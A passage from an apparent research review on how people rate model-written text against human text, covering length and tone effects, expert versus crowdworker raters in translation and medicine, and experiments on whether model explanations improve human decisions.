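This gives *q* = 7.0 and *l* = 13.3, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage. But the calculation assumes that lengthening the weaker documents didn't improve them, and it may well have, because a longer legal document can address more of the issues. The researchers acknowledge that the result could reflect either a bias towards length or real differences in substance.

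In the ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected, longer responses scored higher on overall quality until repetition became a problem. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* that people noticed errors best in explanations of medium length. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 ChatGPT explanations, seven of which ended in a wrong conclusion that the researchers had planted. They estimate that participants rejected a wrong explanation 54% of the time when it was medium length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long.

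That result is weak evidence about the effect of length. The researchers sorted the explanations by word count instead of writing several versions of each, so the three groups covered different questions. With only seven wrong explanations in total, one easy question could account for much of the difference.

### Confident and hesitant wording

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, stated certainty strongly affected participants' confidence in the answers of all three models. Their confidence was lowest when an answer began "I am not sure", higher when it began "I am somewhat sure", and highest when it began "I am sure". Trusting such phrases is reasonable when they reflect how likely the answer is to be right. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong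 ones.

A confident tone can also make people miss errors they are looking for. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and raters saw only the responses. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and inconsistencies, where the response misrepresented information in the request. The requests included news articles to summarise, so this second measure is close to what the emotion study called factuality. The researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 responses themselves to estimate the real error rates. The table excludes refusals.

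| Instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors of both kinds in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers' rate of factual errors was more than half the researchers' rate for hesitant responses, but only about an eleventh of it for assertive ones.

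The researchers' own error rates are the less certain part of this comparison. These rates are consistent with counts of 6 errors in 48 hesitant responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and the people counting knew the experiment's purpose. The hesitant responses may therefore not have contained fewer errors. But even equal accuracy across all three versions would not explain why the crowdworkers reported three times as many factual errors in the hesitant responses as in the assertive ones.

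The hesitant responses also tended to be shorter, and some were much less helpful. When told to be hesitant, one model answered a question about how to make sloe gin by saying it didn't know much about that but could explain how to make regular gin. When told to be assertive, it gave a recipe. Crowdworkers may have marked down the hesitant responses for being short or missing the point, as well as for sounding unsure.

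Technical language did not have the same effect. Hosking and colleagues also asked for responses in simple words and in technical ones, and crowdworkers reported factual errors at nearly the same rate in both (5.1% and 4.4%), so technical vocabulary alone apparently doesn't make a text seem more accurate.

Across all responses, ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. This figure is harder to interpret than the experiment, because the researchers asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a good answer is likely to be persuasive whatever its tone.

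Zhan and colleagues did not consider tone as a possible cause of ChatGPT's lead in the emotion study, or measure how confident the rationales sounded. In their example about masks, the annotator's denial is as firm as ChatGPT's, so it doesn't suggest a difference in confidence.

Because tone affects ratings, some kinds of extra length could lower a score. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) examines how models add qualifications when they rewrite a text. Two people who checked a sample of these additions judged most of them redundant, yet AI reviewers gave lower scores when the researchers removed them. Human readers found the heavily qualified versions harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain. If sounding uncertain makes people suspect errors, a rationale padded with caveats would score lower than one padded with a summary of the post.

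### How one judgement affects another

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether raters can judge factuality separately from other qualities. They included some responses that a model had written for a different request, and they told raters to judge factuality regardless of the request. These responses should score badly for relevance but no worse for factuality, because a true statement remains true when it answers the wrong question. Raters still marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often.

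The researchers suspect a halo effect, but some responses may also have been harder to check without their context. A summary of a news article, for example, is difficult to verify without the article. Missing context wouldn't explain the extra self-contradictions, which raters can find by reading the response alone.

The questions raters answer can also affect their overall verdict. One group scored only the overall quality of responses, while another first checked the same responses for errors. The second group's overall scores were more closely related to the errors.

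This difference changed the ranking of the human-written texts. The raters saw responses from four models alongside reference texts from the original datasets, such as professionally written news summaries. The reference texts came last for quality among raters who had checked for errors first, though only by 0.01 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and third out of five among raters who scored only quality.

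As in the emotion study, raters marked factual errors in more of the human texts (8.3%) than of the models' responses (4.2% to 6.9%, depending on the model). The researchers did not check this set themselves, so the human texts may really have contained more errors. With about 180 texts from each source, the differences could also be due to chance.

### Changing what raters know

Other experiments leave the text unchanged and give raters more information about it. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to search questions. One answer in each pair drew on relevant documents, while the other covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory. Participants said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with notes about each answer's sources or coverage.

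Without the notes, participants put more trust in the better answer in 84 of 300 cases. With the notes, they did so in 165. The remaining cases include some in which they trusted both answers equally. But participants evidently couldn't tell reliably from the wording alone which answer had better support.

Participants often explained their choices by saying that an answer was clear, practical or full of specific examples. These comments are suggestive at best, because the researchers did not vary clarity or style. Some participants may also have followed blunt hints in the notes, such as the statement that a response "has no traceable origin". Six of the 21 participants provided 60% of the judgements.

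An experiment closer to the emotion study would highlight the sentences in the post that support each rationale and test whether ChatGPT's lead changes.

### The missing experiment on copying

None of these experiments varied copying on its own. Goldberg and colleagues came closest, because some of their padding was text from the paper's abstract. But they combined it with other kinds of padding and reported one result for all of them, so raters may have responded to the familiar wording, to the extra length or to both.

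Showing some raters paraphrases of the same length as the copied sentences would separate the two. Until someone runs a test like this, the evidence on copying will come mainly from the studies of summaries.

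## Expert raters and lay raters

Raters who can't easily judge a text's claims may rely on its length or tone. If that is why model rationales score well, people who know the subject should be less impressed by them. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed many errors the researchers caught, but the researchers also knew what the experiment was for. Studies that give the same texts to expert and lay raters are a better test.

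### Explaining a prediction

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) used a system that predicts whether someone is a good credit risk or likely to develop diabetes, and answers questions about its predictions by filling in templates. They took 20 exchanges from an earlier user study and had a GPT model write a new reply for each, using the same information. Nine AI experts and eleven lay people then rated the original and new replies from 1 to 5, although not everyone rated every exchange.

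The exchanges covered four types of explanation. Some replies drew on medical or financial knowledge, some described similar cases, some gave counterfactuals (changes to the person's data that would have changed the prediction), and the rest covered feature importance (how much each piece of data pushed the prediction one way or the other). The table gives the average scores for factual correctness.

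| Type of explanation | Experts, template | Experts, model | Lay raters, template | Lay raters, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Domain knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Feature importance | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts scored the templates well above the model (p < 0.01). Lay raters scored the model slightly higher, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.42). The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the result as a reversal, with lay raters judging the model's replies "more factually accurate".

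Overall, the two groups gave the model's replies almost the same score, but lay raters scored the templates nearly a full point lower than experts did. The templates were filled with the system's own output, so their facts should mostly have been right, and the lay raters seem to have marked down correct text. Feustel and colleagues describe some of the templates as technical and less polished, which may be why. If the crowdworkers in the emotion study reacted similarly, they may have underrated the students' short rationales rather than overrated ChatGPT's.

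Experts gave the model's feature-importance replies an average of 2.35, while lay raters gave them 3.29. The model wrote these replies from a text description of a bar chart and sometimes got the direction of the bars wrong. But experts scored the model's replies higher than lay raters did for domain knowledge and similar cases. Their knowledge seems to have helped them tell good replies from bad ones, without making them stricter about the model in general.

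Both groups found the model's replies more useful than the templates. The experts' average rating was 4.19 for the model and 2.94 for the templates, and the lay raters' averages were 3.94 and 2.49. So experts who thought the model less accurate still thought it explained the prediction better.

The factual correctness scores are unreliable, however, because the raters barely agreed on them. Even among the three most consistent raters in each group, alpha was 0.018 for the experts and 0.036 for the lay raters. Some of the disagreement may be due to scores bunching near the top of the scale, since the experts' alpha rose to 0.295 for feature importance, where the model made obvious mistakes. But that figure comes from only five model replies and 20 expert ratings of them. A technical fault also kept some charts from appearing, and the researchers had to recruit extra raters to fill gaps.

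The comparison also has no human writers, only a template. A template is easy to beat on usefulness but hard to beat on factual correctness, because it leaves little room for invented content. Raters also had to count any information missing from the supplied context as incorrect, however plausible, which made the template even harder to beat on correctness. A model that added a true fact about diabetes would therefore lose points, whereas extra detail could help a rationale in the emotion study.

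### What happened in machine translation

Machine translation has a longer record of experts and lay people rating human and machine text. WMT, an annual conference, runs a shared task in which people rate translations by many systems, with human translations mixed in. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had three groups rate translations from the 2020 task. Crowdworkers and a group of professional translators used the same scale from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked every error they found, and the researchers converted the errors into penalty points, usually five for a major error and one for a minor one.

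The results for four of the ten Chinese-to-English translations, with their ranks, were as follows.

| Translation | Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |

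The first two columns differ mainly in who did the rating. Crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh, though all ten averages were within 0.28 points of each other. Professionals rated both human translations clearly higher than the machine translations. Their averages are also less noisy because they rated each passage three times, while crowdworkers rated each once, but noise alone shouldn't make people systematically underrate human work.

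The gap between human and machine translations was wider when raters marked errors than when they scored on a scale. On the scale, the better human translation led the best machine translation by 0.31 points out of 6. When raters marked errors, its penalty was about a third lower than the machine translation's. A rater who has to point to each error can't mark a translation down for a vague sense that something is off, or pass it because it reads smoothly.

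Like the professionals, the crowdworkers ranked the two ordinary human translations first and second for English to German. Linguists had produced a third human version by rewording an existing translation as heavily as they could. The professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers ranked it fifth, behind two of them. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations that are easy to check.

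This is probably the closest evidence that lay raters reward text for staying near its source, an explanation suggested in the emotion study, but it is still indirect. Professionals also scored the reworded version well below the ordinary human ones (4.32 against 4.90 and 5.16), so the heavy rewording may have made the text worse.

### When professionals prefer the machine

Machine translation systems from 2020 are now out of date, and professional raters no longer reliably rank human translations first. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had a human translation, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16.

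The type of rater may still have mattered. Professional translators or linguists rated six of the 15 language pairs, and the human translation reached the top group in five of them. Paid crowdworkers or a mixed university group of linguists, researchers and students rated the other nine, and the human translation reached the top group in only one. If the type of rater made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But the professionals' pairs included Icelandic and Estonian, where machine translation was weaker, so the pattern is only suggestive.

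Kocmi and colleagues also describe a closer check of the Serbian translations, in which a researcher with translation experience found that the original raters had left some non-existent words unmarked and had marked some correct passages as errors. After re-rating 40 documents, the researcher concluded that the official scores might have underestimated the human translation, though Gemini's translation still came out clearly better.

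The most careful expert comparison also favours machines on accuracy. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators re-rate English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 shared task. The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds under the shared task's usual method, and marked about seven times as many errors as the original raters. The table gives their average scores out of 100 for the three best translations.

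| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 |
| Human | 80.8 | 87.1 |

The human translation was the most fluent but scored lower for accuracy than two machine translations. A halo effect from fluency can't explain this result, because raters who mistook fluency for accuracy would have favoured the human translation. The machine translations may have contained fewer errors in meaning. But the study covers only one human translation in one language pair, and another human translator might have done better.

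Popov and colleagues also had a second group rate the same passages with the shared task's own method. These raters were native Russian speakers with strong English, but they were not necessarily trained in translation. They took about two and a half minutes per passage and found five times as many errors as the original raters. Much of the apparent effect of expertise may therefore come from time and care, although the researchers also selected this group more strictly for its English.

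Even professionals can disagree with each other. In the 2025 shared task, professionals ranked the human English-to-Japanese translation first, at 89.2 to Gemini's 85.8. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate ten of these translations again, using a scale with more detailed instructions. Gemini led by 80.4 to 75.5 when raters saw one translation at a time, and by 83.2 to 81.3 when they saw three together. Seeing alternatives seems to have helped the human translation.

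WMT (2026) again planned to have people evaluate the systems in its 2026 task. The released ratings cover 48 systems and over 561,000 marked errors, according to *In the Blind* (2026). The task included two kinds of human translation, one written from scratch and one made by correcting an existing draft. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that gave the corrected versions an average rank of 1.3 and the ones written from scratch an average rank of 13.3. People may not agree with the judge, but the difference shows that "human translation" can mean very different things.

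### Physicians judging physicians

Medicine provides the best-known case of experts preferring a model's text. Ayers and colleagues (2023) took patients' questions from a public online forum and compared physicians' replies with ChatGPT's. Three health professionals rated ChatGPT's replies higher for quality and empathy, but did not score accuracy separately. ChatGPT's replies had a median length of 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians'.

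The raters knew the subject, but they were comparing short forum replies with chatbot replies four times as long. The physicians were presumably writing quickly, and a longer reply has room for reassurance as well as information. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a later study of the same kind of replies, found that a large sample of online participants also preferred the chatbot's. The chatbot's replies contained more medical information, more encouragement to follow up and more acknowledgement of the patient's feelings, which apparently appealed to both lay people and professionals.

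*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal et al., 2023) reports a more detailed comparison. Physicians compared answers to consumers' medical questions from Med-PaLM 2, a Google model adapted for medicine, with answers by other physicians. They preferred the model's answers on eight of nine measures, including reasoning and agreement with medical consensus. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant information, which physicians could evidently notice in an answer even when they preferred it on most measures.

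In a study from a hospital in Hanover, by contrast, physicians almost always preferred the human-written answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions about medicines that health professionals, mostly physicians, had sent to the hospital's drug information centre. Three physicians with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience compared the centre's answers with those of GPT-3.5 and preferred the centre's in 69, 68 and 70 cases respectively, although the centre's answers were usually much shorter (a median of 77 words, compared with 186).

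| Rater's experience | Centre's answers with factual errors | ChatGPT's answers with factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 of 70 | 32 of 70 |
| 4 years | 5 of 70 | 23 of 70 |
| 23 years | 12 of 70 | 39 of 70 |

The most experienced physician found the most errors in both sets of answers. The gap between the two sets was almost the same for this physician (27 answers) as for the least experienced one (28). The physician with four years' experience found fewer errors in ChatGPT's answers than the one with a single year. With only one person at each level, individual strictness could explain these differences as well as experience could.

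The errors also differed in kind, which a single count of errors doesn't show. The worst ones in the centre's answers were omissions, such as not mentioning that two drugs together increase the risk of bleeding. ChatGPT described tazobactam, which is given with antibiotics, as a sedative.

The human answers in Hanover were much stronger than typical forum replies. Staff spent roughly 30 to 120 minutes on each, and a senior physician approved it. The questions were also harder, and the researchers entered them in German. The chatbot's answers were longer than the physicians' in both this study and the one by Ayers and colleagues, so length alone can't determine which answers experts prefer.

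The Hanover result has a serious weakness, though. The raters, who also co-wrote the paper, correctly identified ChatGPT's answers in at least 69 of 70 cases. They may have marked answers down because they knew a chatbot had written them. Participants in the study of chatbot empathy rated replies as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was.

Newer models have done well against weaker human replies. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, a 2026 study that again used health questions from Reddit, assessors rated Gemini 2.5 Pro favourably more than 90% of the time in nine of ten areas, and GPT-5 in seven. They rated replies from accounts labelled as physicians' unfavourably at least 45% of the time in nine areas. This is good evidence that current models write better replies than physicians post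 on Reddit, but it doesn't show how the models would compare with a hospital team that had an hour to answer.

*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared chatbots with a group of experts on questions about weight-loss surgery. The chatbots scored higher for accuracy and completeness and gave fewer misleading or potentially harmful answers. The researchers deliberately chose general questions that chatbots could be expected to answer correctly. The top grade required an answer to be "comprehensive and accurate", so a correct but brief answer could get a lower grade.

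### Spotting errors and wanting more

Subject knowledge helps most when a rater needs it to see the mistake. A rater can't tell from a sentence's wording that tazobactam isn't a sedative, and someone who can't read a feature-importance chart may not notice that an explanation has reversed what the chart shows. In the emotion study, by contrast, the crowdworkers could check most claims by reading the post carefully, without training in psychology.

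Replacing the crowdworkers with psychologists would probably change the factuality scores less than replacing lay raters with experts would for questions about drugs. Giving the crowdworkers more time, or asking them to mark each error, might change the scores more. Psychologists would have a clearer advantage in judging interpretations, such as whether a narrator who asks for advice feels in control of the situation.

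Experts' preference for fuller answers seems harder to remove. The AI experts preferred the model's replies for usefulness even though they found more problems with them. Wu and Aji's experts also marked down correct answers for being short. Even researchers rating peer reviews in their own field were impressed by padding.

Expertise might even make short answers look worse, because an expert knows what is missing. The Hanover raters' comments showed that they counted some omissions as errors, and the most experienced physician faulted three times as many of the centre's answers as the least experienced did. If that physician was noticing missing warnings, the lower marks were fair. A psychologist reading the students' one-sentence rationales might likewise notice several omissions.

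But experts don't always prefer longer answers. The Hanover physicians almost always preferred the shorter ones, in a comparison where the shorter answers were sound and the longer ones often weren't. Under their definition of quality, they also had to penalise irrelevant or redundant material, which raters in most of the other studies weren't asked to do.

Researchers could test how much expertise matters for rationales by giving psychologists and crowdworkers the same human and model texts, the same scale and the same amount of time. Both groups would mark false statements, omissions and irrelevant additions separately. If crowdworkers favour the model because they miss its errors, the psychologists should mark more false statements in its rationales and give it a smaller lead. If the students' rationales leave too much out, the psychologists may prefer the model by a wider margin than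 the crowdworkers do.

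## Do readers decide better with model explanations?

The usefulness scores in the emotion study measure how informative the rationales seemed, not whether anyone judged better after reading them. Other experiments count how many questions people get right with and without an explanation. These experiments use exam questions, puzzles and factual claims, so they can't show whether ChatGPT's high score was justified, but they do compare how good an explanation seems with how much it helps readers answer correctly.

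### Counting corrected answers

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers answered a question, read a model's rationale and answered again. Five people answered each question, and the researchers took the majority answer. They called a rationale useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and not useful if people ended up wrong. If people were right both times, they labelled the rationale "unsure", since it might have made no difference.

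On yes/no questions that require several facts, 20% of GPT-3's rationales were useful, 26% were not, and 54% were classed as unsure. On science questions, 16% were useful, 54% were not, and 30% were classed as unsure.

People already knew the answer to more than half of the yes/no questions, so the 20% understates how often they corrected a wrong answer after reading a rationale. Where they started out wrong, they ended up right at least 44% of the time (20.3 ÷ (20.3 + 25.8)). The bigger problem is that the "not useful" group mixes rationales that failed to correct a mistake with rationales that caused one. People were right on 74% of the yes/no questions after reading, but they could have been right on anywhere from 54% to 80% before, so the published shares don't show whether GPT-3's rationales helped on balance.

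A model that answers well doesn't necessarily explain well. T5-Large, a smaller model than GPT-3, got more of the yes/no questions right (67% against 60%), but people answered wrongly after reading 44% of its rationales. Across all the models, whether a model answered correctly barely predicted whether its rationale was useful (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1).

A rationale can even be useful when it is false. One question asked whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, an early twentieth-century movement. According to the rationale, the movement began in the late 1600s and Capone was born in 1888. The first date is more than two centuries too early, but the reader still reaches the right answer, which is yes.

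Joshi and colleagues also had people judge the rationales on eight properties. No single property or pair of properties predicted usefulness well. A combination of six, including conciseness (no redundant material) and novelty (information that the question doesn't contain), had a small positive link to usefulness. This is weak evidence against the idea that wordy restatement helps readers, since someone who has the wrong answer learns nothing from a text that repeats the question.

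People did better on new, related questions when they used human-written rationales than when they used the models'. This isn't a fair comparison of writing, because the human rationales always supported the right answer, while the models had answered between 33% and 43% of the original yes/no questions wrong.

### Law-school admission questions

The best result for model explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave each of 80 science and engineering students ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and paid for correct answers. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answer to each question, and the researchers had picked the questions so that six of these answers were right and four were wrong.

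The students were in four groups of 20, which differed in what came with the model's answer. In the table, "recovered" means a student chose the right option when the model chose a wrong one.

| Shown with the model's answer | Questions right | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
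| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Model's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Only the students with model explanations scored above the model's own 60%. They scored 17 points higher than the students with expert explanations. About 12.5 of those points came from following the model's correct answers more often, and 4.5 from answering correctly more often when the model was wrong. When the model was wrong, they were still wrong more than half the time.

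The lead in overall accuracy is statistically significant (p < 0.001), although it comes from only ten questions. The evidence on recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test result for recovery as for overall accuracy, to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

The model explanations helped the students more than the expert explanations did, and the students also rated them clearer, at 4.40 out of 5 compared with 3.70.

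However, the explanations differed in much more than who wrote them. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, so its explanations should have had four to eight sentences, while the expert explanations had at most two. Researchers in an earlier study had condensed the expert explanations from a commercial preparation guide. The guide explained only the right options, so the earlier researchers wrote the explanations for the wrong ones themselves, in the same style.

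This probably gave the model a large advantage. Students with the model's text could compare comments on all four options, including the right one, while students with the expert text apparently saw a short case for the option the model had chosen. When that option was wrong, a researcher had written the "expert" explanation to justify a wrong answer.

The researchers also instructed the model to describe what each option says. Restating an option adds no information, but it may well help readers who find the wording hard to follow. Most or all of the students were recruited in Israel, so many were probably reading in a second language.

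The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fuller model explanation can improve decisions, but weak evidence that models explain better than experts. A fairer test would either ask an expert to comment on all four options or limit the model to two sentences about its chosen answer.

The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Students who worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Groups that saw an AI system's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding an explanation, a heat map or probabilities to the answer made no significant difference. Students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from only 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, though chance could account for the differences.

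In another round, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: first alone, then after seeing the AI system's answer, and finally after seeing its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but seeing the explanation didn't raise it further (48.8%). Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after they saw the answer, then rose to 3.81 after they saw the explanation.

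Cohen and colleagues suggest that words help more with verbal problems than with visual ones. A student can compare a comment about an argument directly with the argument, but has to translate a comment about shapes back into shapes. The two tasks also used different models, which could explain the difference in results instead. If the researchers are right, rationales about a forum post are closer to the LSAT case, because readers can check them against the post.

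### Explanations for wrong answers

In most other experiments, explanations improve people's decisions when the model is right and worsen them when it is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions each. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

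In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims written to fool readers were true. Some participants saw GPT-3.5's explanation of why a claim was true or false, others saw ten Wikipedia passages, and others had no help. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

The table gives the share of questions or claims that people got right in the two experiments.

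| Experiment | What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61% | 49% |
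| Si and colleagues | Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Si and colleagues | Model's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |

The harm looks larger in the second experiment partly because the comparison group saw only the claim, without the model's verdict. The drop from 49% to 35% therefore combines the effect of a wrong verdict with the effect of the argument for it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, everyone saw the model's answer, so the gain of 11 points and the loss of 4.6 come from the explanation itself.

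Explanations save readers time. Crowdworkers took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the Wikipedia passages, and their overall accuracy was almost the same (74% and 73%). But they spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so the wrong explanations don't seem to have made them suspicious.

When Si and colleagues asked people how they had decided, a common answer was that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. These are only self-reports, but they give some support to the idea that text seems more credible when it resembles a source. Some of the quotations were wrong, which suggests that this resemblance can also mislead.

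Readers do catch some errors, mostly when an explanation contradicts itself. Three of the twelve explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When Theta was wrong, people got 30.3% of questions right if the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% if it was consistent. In the fact-checking experiment, self-contradiction was also the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting an explanation.

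Explanations can also leave average accuracy unchanged. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation, which ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive. People followed both right and wrong predictions more often when they came with explanations, but their accuracy did not clearly change (p = 0.44).

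### Arguing for and against the answer

One remedy is to show readers both sides. Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 argue that each claim was true and that it was false. Readers' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the rest, because readers now had to choose between two arguments. With a model that is right 78% of the time, overall accuracy comes to about 69%, lower than with ordinary explanations.

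Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, got a better result with two-sided arguments. They showed high-school graduates answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each person judged the correctness of eight answers, four of which were right.

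The researchers define false trust as the percentage of a reader's accepted answers that are wrong. Someone who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false-trust rate of 40%. Each of the five groups had 25 participants. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before answering, and another saw a summary of the trace.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly | False trust |
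|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |

People who saw arguments for and against accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones than people who saw no explanation, but the evidence is weak. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point drop in how often people accepted them could easily be due to chance.

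Palod and colleagues say that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their own figures false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. They think this is because participants couldn't judge a bare answer at all.

The result is also confusing because false trust is measured as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. One-sided arguments led people to accept slightly more wrong answers (58.0% against 54.2%) but many more right ones, so false trust fell. For someone who worries mainly about accepted errors, the acceptance rate for wrong answers is the more relevant measure.

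### Why the model's accuracy matters

These results are easier to reconcile once we ask how often the model was right. Suppose that an explanation adds *g* percentage points to readers' accuracy when the model is right and takes away *l* points when it is wrong. If the model is right a share *p* of the time, the net change is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

In the fact-checking experiment, explanations raised readers' accuracy by 26 points over no help, to 87%, when the model was right, and lowered it by 14 points, to 35%, when the model was wrong. At those rates, if a model is right about 78 of 100 claims, readers with explanations should judge about 76 correctly (78 × 0.87 + 22 × 0.35). The next table repeats the calculation for better and worse models, using the same rates.

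| Claims the model gets right, of 100 | Readers right with no help | With Wikipedia passages | With model explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 77 | 82 |
| 78 | 58 | 74 | 76 |
| 50 | 55 | 67 | 61 |
| 20 | 51 | 59 | 45 |

The same explanations can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on the model and the alternative. They are better than no help if the model is right more than 35% of the time. To be better than Wikipedia passages, they need a model that is right about 70% of the time, because the passages do less harm when the model is wrong.

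The calculation assumes that readers behave the same way however often the model errs. But people who keep finding mistakes may become more careful. A better model may also make errors that are harder to spot, which would increase the loss from each error even as errors become rarer.

Researchers also often set the model's accuracy themselves. Kim and Palod and their colleagues set it at 50%, and Cohen and colleagues at 60%, so that readers would see plenty of errors. Current models do much better than that on ordinary questions, so averages from these experiments probably understate how much explanations help in everyday use. The results for wrong answers still matter whenever a model makes a mistake.

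By contrast, the emotion study kept only roughly correct ratings, which are the cases where an explanation is most likely to help.

The LSAT result doesn't fit the trade-off, because model explanations helped students both when the model's answer was right and when it was wrong. This may be because the explanations commented on every option. Like an argument for and against, the comments gave students something to weigh against the model's choice, and students could check each comment against the question.

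### When ratings and results disagree

People's ratings of an explanation are often a poor measure of whether it helped them. Participants in the Theta experiment rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Responses with explanations but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Even the self-contradictory explanations averaged 5.13.

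The same participants rated responses with only sources much lower, at 4.45 for right answers and 3.90 for wrong ones. But with half of the answers wrong, they got 52.6% of questions right with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. They did better with sources even though 189 of the 308 never clicked on a link.

These ratings aren't unreasonable, but they measure how convincing the argument looks. Someone who doesn't know that an answer is wrong can judge only the argument for it, and a paragraph of reasons is a better argument than a list of links.

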